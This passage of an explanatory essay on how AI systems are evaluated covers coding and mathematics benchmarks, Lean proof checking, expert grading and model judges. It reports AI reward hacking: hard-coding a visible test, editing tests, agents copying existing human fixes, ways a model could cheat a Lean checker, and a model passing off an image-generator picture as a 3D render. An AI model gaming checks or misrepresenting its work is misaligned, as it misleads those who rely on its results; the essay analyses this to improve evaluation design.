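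OpenAI soon withdrew that recommendation. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review led by AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. This time the reviewers also looked for lax tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered lax tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

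If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score at most 70% by solving the sound ones, so the model with the best score, 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lax tests probably account for some of these passes. For others, the model would have had to guess or remember an unstated requirement.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people judge coding benchmarks, but its explanation for the flaws is convincing. Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions with colleagues. They had no reason to make the tests fair to someone who would solve the problem differently. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks for testing AI, which should help but costs more than collecting old issues.

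### High scores without the work

A system can also get a high score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Suppose the agent working on the tax bug could see the test, which checks the total for an order of a $30 scarf and a $50 gift card. It could add a line that gives the right total for that order and leave the bug in place for every other order. If it could edit the test, it could make the test accept any total.

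Hiding the tests prevents both tricks, but agents can find others. In its August 2025 study, METR read the runs that had passed all the tests. In several, the agent had gone to GitHub, where the projects keep their code, and found the change a human had already written for the same issue. METR excluded these runs. Their code may well have been correct, so better tests would not have exposed the problem, and someone had to look at how the agent had arrived at the code.

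Looking up an existing solution is sensible for a programmer at work, but it is a problem in a test because the score should show whether the agent can fix faults that nobody has fixed yet. Training can make this sort of behavior more common, because developers who reward a model for passing tests also reward any trick that passes them. METR warns that pushing up automatic scores may amplify reward hacking.

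### Answers and proofs in mathematics

Mathematics looks ideal for automatic scoring because an answer is either right or wrong. Mathematicians wrote original problems for FrontierMath, a test that Epoch AI runs. The model can reason at length and run calculations before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else.

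Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath. Its problem writers, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, spent weeks on small research projects and condensed the results into questions whose answers a program could check. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tier 4 is now saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them.

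Even here, an audit found mistakes in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score then went up, while the ranking stayed similar. Better questions therefore explain some of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but well under half. OpenAI funded the benchmark and so has access to many of the problems, but an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see (50%) than on those it could (18%).

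A correct answer also doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone that AI models solved with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The answers were valid, but the models avoided part of the mathematics that the problems were supposed to test. Pantone also wrote the last problem to be solved, and he found Astra's solution to it quite close to his own.

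Checking the whole proof closes this gap. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes a statement and every step of its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to build a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular and that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one.

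The checking program is designed for models that may try to cheat. A model could redefine a word in the conjecture to make the conjecture trivially true, add the result as an assumption, or switch off the kernel's checks while its own proof compiles. The program therefore compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only three standard axioms, and runs the entire proof through the kernel again in a separate environment. The model also works without internet access, so it can't look up a solution as METR's agents did.

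Requiring proofs in Lean nearly eliminates the risk of accepting a wrong one, but it can still reject good mathematics. A model may find a correct argument and run out of money before it has written every step in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof in which an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that the paper could cite. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures and four other models settled none. In further attempts, most of them with more money, Astra raised its total to 5. These results depend on skill at writing Lean as well as at mathematics.

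Epoch AI's other collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids this burden. It consists of 50 unsolved problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half of their places. Nobody knew of one this size, but a program can check a proposed grid by comparing each pair of rows, about 223,000 pairs in all. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI after a team of three people and Claude reported a solution.

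Most open problems don't have this form, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Dan Romik, one of the mathematicians who commented on the collection in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. A disproof would have met the collection's rules, but a proof would not. The checking programs can also be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

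### What a proof checker leaves out

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to check that the statement is the one they care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

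The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 got this extra check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists what the Lean community examined over the next day: whether the formal statement matched the usual one, whether the code compiled and proved that statement, and whether it relied on a fault in the kernel. The proof passed these checks, so the hypothesis is proved.

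But Alpöge released no paper to explain the argument, and 17 million lines are far too many for anyone to read. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians want to know why because the ideas in one proof often help with other problems. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something people can't understand should not count as a proof. Their objection is about the word "proof" and gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true, but it does identify something valuable that the checker doesn't test, which is whether people can understand the argument.

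Automatic checking also can't measure whether a result is important. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that an AI had solved a problem from the mathematician Will Brian, who had tried several times to solve it and rated it as moderately interesting. Four months later, Epoch AI removed the problem from the collection because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. The solution was still correct, but the experts' opinion of its importance had changed. Thomas Bloom, who helped choose the problems, thinks the importance of a solution can take years or decades to become clear.

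Doing mathematics well also means crediting earlier work and explaining the argument. First Proof (2026), a project in which experts grade AI solutions to research problems, found that GPT-6 Astra answered 7 of 10 problems correctly but cited earlier work adequately in only 4. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

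### When a program is enough

Automatic scoring is enough when the check covers everything the user cares about. Someone who needs to know only whether a theorem is true can rely on a Lean proof of the right statement, even if nobody understands it, but someone who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere needs to understand them. A programmer who needs a script to convert one set of files once may care only that the files come out right, which a program can check by comparing them with the originals. She would also want a change to the checkout code to be easy to read and modify, because her colleagues will have to work on it for years.

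Whether the tests are sufficient therefore depends on who is using them, and even insufficient tests can be useful. METR accepts that benchmarks are informative and can help compare models. It objects only to taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues.

Builders can often extend a check to cover more of what users want. A program can enforce formatting rules, measure how much of the new code is covered by the agent's own tests, and time how fast the code runs. This would catch some of the faults that METR's August study found. But the user has to know in advance what to ask for, and maintainers often notice that a change is awkward only when they read it. Each added rule can also reject good work, as the test for "get_annotation" did.

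There are also fewer tasks left that are easy to score and still hard for AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual written questions, which experts can answer in a few hours and a program can grade, no longer challenge the best models. One alternative is to pose problems that no human has solved but a program can still grade, as the Erdős benchmark does. This works for conjectures and for goals like making a program faster, but not for documentation, which somebody still has to read and judge.

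## Scoring open-ended work with human experts

When no program can check whether documentation is clear or a product decision is sensible, an expert has to read the work and judge it. Graders usually do this in one of three ways.

Suppose an AI system writes a memo advising the online shop on whether to sell subscriptions, drop the little-used feature or speed up its pages. In absolute grading, an experienced manager reads the memo and gives it a mark, or says, for example, whether she would act on it. METR's maintainers graded this way when they accepted or rejected changes to their code. The manager's answer is close to what the shop wants to know. But she has to choose her own standard, so two managers who see the same strengths and faults in a memo may still grade it differently.

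In rubric grading, the test builders write a list of criteria in advance and assign points to each. The memo might earn two points for estimating how many customers use the feature and one for comparing the costs of all three options. The manager then has less to decide, and the shop can see where the memo fell short. However, the builders have to foresee what will matter. A memo can earn most of the points and still recommend something foolish, and one that finds a better fourth option may get no credit for it.

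In blind pairwise comparison, a manager reads two memos, one from an AI system and one from a consultant, and picks the better one without knowing who wrote which. She doesn't need a fixed standard. But the result depends on how good the consultant is, and the better memo may still be useless.

The scoring procedure can greatly affect the result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. A model can evidently earn many of the points on a rubric without doing the work well enough for the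 employer.

### Vermont's portfolios

Schools have far more experience than AI researchers with grading open-ended work. In the early 1990s Vermont became the first US state to assess its students partly through portfolios, which are collections of students' classwork. Raters scored fourth and eighth graders' portfolios in writing and mathematics. The state hoped to improve teaching and to get accurate data for policy decisions.

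Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993) found in *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* that agreement between two raters scoring the same student's work was, on average, low in both subjects. ASCD's *The Promise of Portfolios* gives reliability coefficients of 0.33 to 0.43, while standardized writing assessments often reach 0.70 or more. Six people would have had to score each portfolio to raise reliability from 0.4 to 0.8, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which applies to raters as well as tasks.

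Daniel Koretz, who led the study at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said the scores were essentially meaningless (Rothman, 1992). RAND advised Vermont to publish only statewide results. That advice makes sense because a statewide average can cancel out much of the noise in individual scores.

Vermont changed its portfolio program in many ways for the second year. Koretz, Klein and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year*, found that raters scored mathematics portfolios clearly more reliably that year than in the first. Education Week (1993) gives reliability coefficients of 0.72 to 0.79 for mathematics, but only 0.56 and 0.63 for writing. The researchers called the writing coefficients "low by any standards."

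These figures overstate the improvement. The researchers described the change in writing as slight, which would be odd if reliability had risen from about 0.4 to about 0.6. The first-year figures probably average the reliability of separate criteria, while the later ones may describe total scores, which are usually more reliable. Vermont also changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain in mathematics came from better rater training.

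For writing, RAND's summary of the second-year report (1994) suggests more conventional tasks and simpler rubrics, perhaps one for each genre. These changes would probably have raised agreement, but also made the portfolios more like the standardized tests they were supposed to improve on. According to Education Week (1995), the writing scores did not become reliable enough to report below the state level until around 1995, after seven years of development and evaluation. RAND concluded in *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995) that the program had so far largely failed to provide high-quality data about students, although its effects on teaching were promising.

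### More raters or more tasks

A score based on too few tasks can be unreliable even when raters agree perfectly. In *The Reliability of Mathematics Portfolio Scores*, Klein and colleagues (1995) found that the pieces within one Vermont portfolio often varied greatly in quality, so a student's score depended partly on which pieces the raters saw. Shavelson, Baxter and Gao (1993) similarly found that the choice of task affected scores more than the choice of rater in performance assessments, in which students carry out a task instead of choosing an answer.

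Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, shows how to work out which of the two matters more. It divides the error in a score into parts with different causes. If several AI systems all attempt the same *n* tasks, and the same *m* raters grade everything, then:

reliability = S / (S + ST/*n* + SR/*m* + E/(*nm*))

S is the variance from real differences in the systems' average quality. ST is the variance from the quality gaps between systems changing from task to task. SR is the variance from raters favoring different systems, and E is everything else, including raters' careless mistakes. The formula leaves out task difficulty and rater harshness because they affect every system equally.

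In an invented example, S is 0.25, ST is 0.50, SR is 0.02 and E is 0.23. With one task and one rater, the reliability is 0.25. Adding three raters raises it to only 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.005 + 0.0575), or 0.31. Using eight tasks with one rater instead raises it to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.02 + 0.02875), or 0.69.

| Tasks | Raters | Gradings per system | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
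| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 0.85 |

With only one task, even an unlimited number of raters can't raise the reliability above 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. They would measure precisely how good each system's memo about the shop was, but the systems might rank differently on the next memo.

The example assumes that raters agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 between two raters' scores on the same task. That is much higher than in Vermont's first year. If raters were noisier, adding raters would help more, but adding tasks would still help too, because each new task also brings a new grading. The main argument for adding raters is that new tasks cost more, since somebody has to write each one and often produce a human answer to compare with the AI's.

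### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used blind pairwise comparison on a large scale. It drew on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks are digital. The resulting 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

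OpenAI then recruited people from these occupations. They had 14 years of experience on average and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each expert wrote tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a report or spreadsheet. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one task in which an account manager for a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a customer. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average and asked for revisions. The full collection has 1,320 tasks, which each take a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them and used these for the human grading.

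The graders worked in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work and explained their choice. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Grading a single model therefore took 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours or more of expert time.

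The comparison was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders could sometimes have guessed the source of the work and let a dislike of AI, or admiration for a particular model, affect their scores.

At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the graders judged as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on the appearance of documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, the top score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many newer results come from a version with AI graders, so they are not directly comparable with the results from human graders.

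Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between the experts by scoring each judgement 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores, so they half agreed if one preferred the model's work and the other called a tie. Agreement averaged 71%.

The experts agreed more often than two graders tossing coins, who would agree 50% of the time. But the average includes some easy cases. GPT-4o, the weakest model, won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If two graders each chose its work at random one time in eight and never declared a tie, they would agree 78% of the time without reading any of the work. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so graders will probably agree less often as models improve.

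GDPval's win rate can also understate how much of a model's work an employer could use, because an answer can lose and still be usable. OpenAI had other experts review a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of these answers bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. They thought 23% were better than the human's work, and most of the rest were acceptable but weaker. However, even a few catastrophic answers may be enough to prevent an employer from using a model without checking its work.

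### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, applies an absolute standard to work that people have already sold. Most of its 240 projects came from experienced freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual jobs. The researchers paid the freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Each project includes the client's brief, any files needed for the job, and what the freelancer delivered. One brief asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations that show off their features.

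These projects are larger than GDPval's tasks. Freelancers reported that a project took 28.9 hours and cost about $630 on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less. Much of the work is video, 3D design, architecture, graphic design, audio and games.

A rater sees the brief, the input files, the freelancer's work and the AI's work, then decides whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Small flaws that the freelancer's work also contains don't count against the AI. Three raters judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

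Mazeika and colleagues first tried writing a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. This was a particular problem in design, where it is hard to specify what makes a result good. Judging each project as a whole was also quicker, because raters could stop as soon as they found a fault that made the work unusable.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best AI agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The reported agreement between raters was 94.4%, but this is weak evidence that the scoring was reliable, because only about 2% of the work passed. Two raters who each passed a random 2% of projects would agree 96% of the time, since both would reject nearly everything.

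There is better evidence that the raters were competent. When they compared two AI systems' work on a three-point scale, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and they preferred opposite systems only 5.9% of the time. Members of the team also rechecked every piece of work that had passed. Two of them regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found no acceptable work that the raters had rejected. However, a sample of 50 can't rule out that the raters wrongly rejected up to 5.8% of projects, in which case Manus's true pass rate would have been about 8%.

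In July 2026 a new set of models did much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Early reports, including one in the newsletter Import AI (2026), put Fable 5 at 16.1%. That figure covered only the 218 projects evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

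Some of the rise came from a better test setup. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized each draft. In the original tests, agents using Scale AI's computer environment had a default limit of one hour. But the models themselves must also have improved, because Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 in the same round, though it had $150 to spend per project and Opus 4.8 had $50.

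Better work is also harder to grade. The raters in the original study needed only 11.4 minutes on average, largely because the failures were often obvious. More than a third of the AI work was incomplete, and nearly a fifth included corrupted files. The July results contain less obvious faults. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to come from a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator and left the 3D model crude and unfinished. A rater would have to open the 3D model to notice. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced raters and giving them more time.

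### What the two tests leave out of a job

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The tests differ in so many ways that the gap can't be due to the grading alone.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical result | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Videos, 3D models, designs |
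| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Grader's question | Which piece of work is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this? |
| Average time per grading | More than an hour | 11 minutes at launch |
| Best human-graded result | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The Remote Labor Index has the more realistic tasks, since most of them come from jobs that clients paid for. But it also leaves out content writing and related categories because AI models could already do many of those projects. This makes sense in a benchmark meant to track progress, but it lowers the automation rate, so the share of freelance work that AI can do could well be higher than the benchmark's 15.8%.

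GDPval leaves out work that needs a lot of unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. Its instructions also give the AI system more information than a manager often would. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helps by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find information and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter versions. According to Brand and Burnham, about 5% of GDPval's tasks have also become easier because they involve predicting events in periods that are now in the past, so a model can look up what happened.

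Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts GDPval's detailed instructions with the vaguer briefs that real freelancers get. There is some difference, but it is smaller than this contrast suggests. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained everything needed to complete the project, and asked the freelancers for whatever was missing. In both benchmarks, the AI system gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. A human freelancer could show the client a rough sketch of the earbuds on the first day and find out that the client wanted something else.

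The Remote Labor Index also excludes teamwork, contact with clients and any work whose value takes time to appear. Its example of the last is improving a website's position in search results, which nobody can judge until the search engines have responded. The shop's product decision has the same problem. An expert grader can judge whether the memo is well argued, but not whether customers will buy the subscriptions.

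Brand and Burnham therefore expect rising scores on these tests to accompany real usefulness, but not the replacement of whole jobs. They think workers would spend less time producing documents and designs, and more time planning, delegating and checking. That is a reasonable reading, because in these tests somebody else has already decided what to make.

### When experts disagree

Critics of expert grading can point to Vermont's portfolio assessments, where graders often gave the same work different scores. When two competent people disagree this way, the score seems to depend on who graded the work, which makes it a poor measure of the work itself.

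GDPval's experts often disagreed about individual comparisons, which is a good reason to distrust one person's score for one piece of work but a much weaker reason to distrust an average over its 220 tasks. Even if the nine gradings of each task carried only as much information as one, the standard error of a model's score would be at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 220), or 3.4 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 7 points either way, which is small enough to separate a model that wins 40% of comparisons from one that wins 74%. Unit tests would give the same result every time, but they can't grade a price quote or an animation.

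Averaging works well when disagreement is random, as when a tired grader overlooks an error or has to choose between two very similar memos. It works less well when graders want different things. Suppose half of the managers want a one-page memo with a clear recommendation, and the other half want a full analysis of every option. An AI system that always writes one page, when compared with one that always writes a full analysis, wins every comparison in the first group and loses every comparison in the second. Its win rate is 50%, the same as if every manager had tossed a coin. Hiring a thousand more managers would make that estimate more precise, but the average still wouldn't show that every manager prefers one memo to the other.

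The test builders can tell these situations apart by giving the same manager the same pair of memos again a few weeks later. She will often change her mind if her first choice was nearly random, but she'll choose the same memo if she firmly prefers short ones. Builders can also check whether the same managers disagree in the same direction on many tasks. In the generalizability formula, a lasting preference for one system over another counts as SR, which is part of the error, but it can help a shop owner who shares that preference decide which system to buy.

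Standards can still differ even among people who work in the same place. METR's maintainers rejected many human changes that their own projects had already accepted. Mixing in human work, as METR did, would also make the Remote Labor Index easier to interpret. If raters judged a second freelancer's work without knowing who had made it and passed only 80% of it, 80% would be a fairer human benchmark than 100%.

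Training raters until they agree doesn't necessarily show whose standard is right. *‘Leading the Nation’--Where?*, a critical opinion article published in the Los Angeles Times in 1998, claims that Vermont teachers disagreed with the experts' scores for sample essays more often than they agreed, and that the experts commonly disagreed with one another. Training the teachers to match the experts would have raised reliability, but it would also have replaced the teachers' ideas of good writing with the experts'. Mazeika and colleagues made their instructions more precise until raters agreed on at least 85% of a sample. They asked everyone to imagine the same "reasonable client", but real clients differ from one another and are not always reasonable.

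High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting problems, and improved its setup in a few other ways, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Clients do care about formatting, and some of the original documents contained black squares where there should have been text. But if every grader is too impressed by a neat document, they will agree with one another and all be wrong. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about whether graders in these tests judge like paying customers or respond to superficial features. Researchers could test this by having clients use the work for a few months, then checking whether they still prefer what the graders preferred.

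Some professions have already spent decades working out a common standard. At the 2025 International Math Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Epoch AI recommends using other established forms of judging this way, such as seeing whether an AI system can publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. Product decisions have no comparable panel, so whoever builds a test of them has to choose a standard and tell readers whose it is.

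## Scoring open-ended work with AI models

Experts need roughly 2,000 hours to grade one AI system on GDPval, and they have to repeat that work for every new model. Many teams therefore use another AI model, called a model judge, as the grader. A model judge can grade a price quote or a memo, which unit tests can't, and it costs far less than an expert. It also makes mistakes, and adding more tasks doesn't remove the effect of those mistakes on the score.

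### How a model judge works

A model judge receives a prompt containing the task, the finished work and instructions on what to decide. Like an expert, it can give a mark, compare two pieces of work or follow a rubric.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, is a detailed example of the rubric approach. An AI agent gets a machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its results without using the original code. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues chose 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper. Each rubric splits the task into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The agent never sees the rubrics, which contain 8,316 of these final requirements in total.

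Each requirement is pass or fail and has a weight. Suppose a rubric for the online shop's memo has a part on costs with weight 2 and a part on customers with weight 1. The memo passes two of three equally weighted requirements on costs, so it scores 2/3 on that part. On customers, it passes a requirement with weight 3 and fails one with weight 1, so it scores 3/4. The total score is the weighted average, (2 × 2/3 + 1 × 3/4) / 3, or about 69%.

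PaperBench's judge grades one requirement at a time. The agent's whole submission is often too long to read at once, so the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads the top ten alongside the paper and the rubric. For some requirements it checks whether the code looks correct, for others whether the code ran, and for others whether the results match the paper's. Before grading, the benchmark runs the agent's code again on a fresh machine, which helps distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed into a file.

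To check the judge, Starace and colleagues had people grade attempts at five papers and compared their decisions with the judge's. The judge they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are deserved with the share of deserved passes that it awards. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. Grading one submission with o3-mini cost about $66, while an expert would take tens of hours. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 but cost $830.

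In PaperBench's main tests in 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 21.0%. Scores depended heavily on which requirements were graded. In a different setup that kept agents from stopping early, o1 scored 24.4% on the full rubrics but 43.4% on a cheaper version that checks only whether the code looks correct. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was just 0.48, so scores based only on reading the code are a poor substitute for scores that also depend on running it.

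HealthBench, also from OpenAI, uses a model to grade replies in 5,000 health conversations against rubrics written by physicians. The conversations cover subjects from emergency referrals to global health. PaperBench's rubrics can refer to published results, but a reply to a patient usually has no single correct version to match, so HealthBench's rubrics describe what physicians want from it. For example, a criterion might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

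### All-or-nothing scores

PaperBench gives partial credit, but some newer benchmarks require the work to meet every criterion. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, was running several of these in late 2026, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One is GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents. Its main score is the share of attempts that meet every criterion.

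Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, is stricter still. Each of its 120 tasks has between 44 and 90 criteria, and three judges from different companies check all of them. A document also scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, such as a quotation that does not appear in the case files. One AI model flags possible false statements, and another tries to show that each flag is mistaken before it counts. Artificial Analysis added this check because legal experts said hallucinations were a main reason they preferred one thorough answer to another.

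An all-or-nothing score can be closer to what an employer needs, since one serious error can make a contract unusable. But it magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a document meets all 55 criteria, the median number for these legal tasks, and a judge has a 98% chance of correctly passing each one. If the mistakes are independent, the document gets full marks only 0.98⁵⁵, or 33%, of the time. If two missed criteria were allowed, it would pass 90% of the time. Artificial Analysis also reports scores that allow one or two misses, which help to show whether a low score comes from bad work or from a few narrow failures.

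### GDPval without the experts

Artificial Analysis also runs GDPval-AA, which uses the 220 public GDPval tasks but replaces the expert graders with AI models. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the first version had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. In version 2.1, each comparison goes to one of three judges, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The judge receives the task, the reference files and two anonymous submissions from different models, then picks the better one.

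A statistical procedure turns these results into Elo ratings, which chess players also use. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three means very little.

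The new grading also changes what the score measures. In OpenAI's version, a win rate near 50% meant that experts liked the model's work about as much as a professional's. Version 2 of GDPval-AA kept a human reference point by placing human work at about 1000 on the scale, according to systems-analysis.ru. Version 2.1 instead fixes the scale by giving one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1600. Claude Opus 5.5's rating implies that it would beat that model in about 82% of comparisons, but doesn't show whether its work is good enough for an employer to use. For example, if every model overlooked the same mistake in a nurse's report, their ratings would stay the same.

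Kapoor and colleagues use GDPval to show that the same tasks can belong to different kinds of evaluation, depending on who grades them. GDPval resembles a close study of realistic work when experts are the graders, but with AI graders it is more like an ordinary benchmark that scores only the outcome. AI grading is still useful for ranking models quickly, but it can't replace expert grading as evidence about whole occupations.

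### What a judge's mistakes do to a score

A judge that is right 85% of the time might seem accurate enough for comparing systems. Even if its mistakes are evenly balanced, however, it distorts the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula:

reported pass rate = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *r*)

Here *t* is the true pass rate, *a* is the share of good work that the judge accepts, and *r* is the share of bad work that it rejects. The first part of the formula counts good work that passes, and the second counts bad work that passes.

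Suppose *a* and *r* are both 0.85 and a system's true pass rate is 10%. The judge passes 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 22%, of the system's work, because most of the work is bad and the judge mistakenly accepts 15% of it. For a system with a true pass rate of 60%, the judge passes 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 57%. The measured difference between the systems is 35 points, but the true difference is 50. Grading more tasks would measure the 22% and the 57% more precisely, but wouldn't bring them closer to the true rates.

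Real judges often make one kind of mistake much more than the other. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, had 14 models evaluate feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The models recognized more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. With rates of exactly 96% and 25%, the same two systems would look almost equally good:

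| | Judge right 85% of the time on good and bad work | Judge accepts 96% of good work, rejects 25% of bad work |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate of 10% | 22% | 77.1% |
| True pass rate of 60% | 57% | 87.6% |
| Reported difference | 35 points | 10.5 points |

Both judges still rank the better system first. Chance aside, a judge will always do this if it accepts good work more often than bad and has the same error rates for both systems.

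Users can reverse the distortion if they know these rates:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1)

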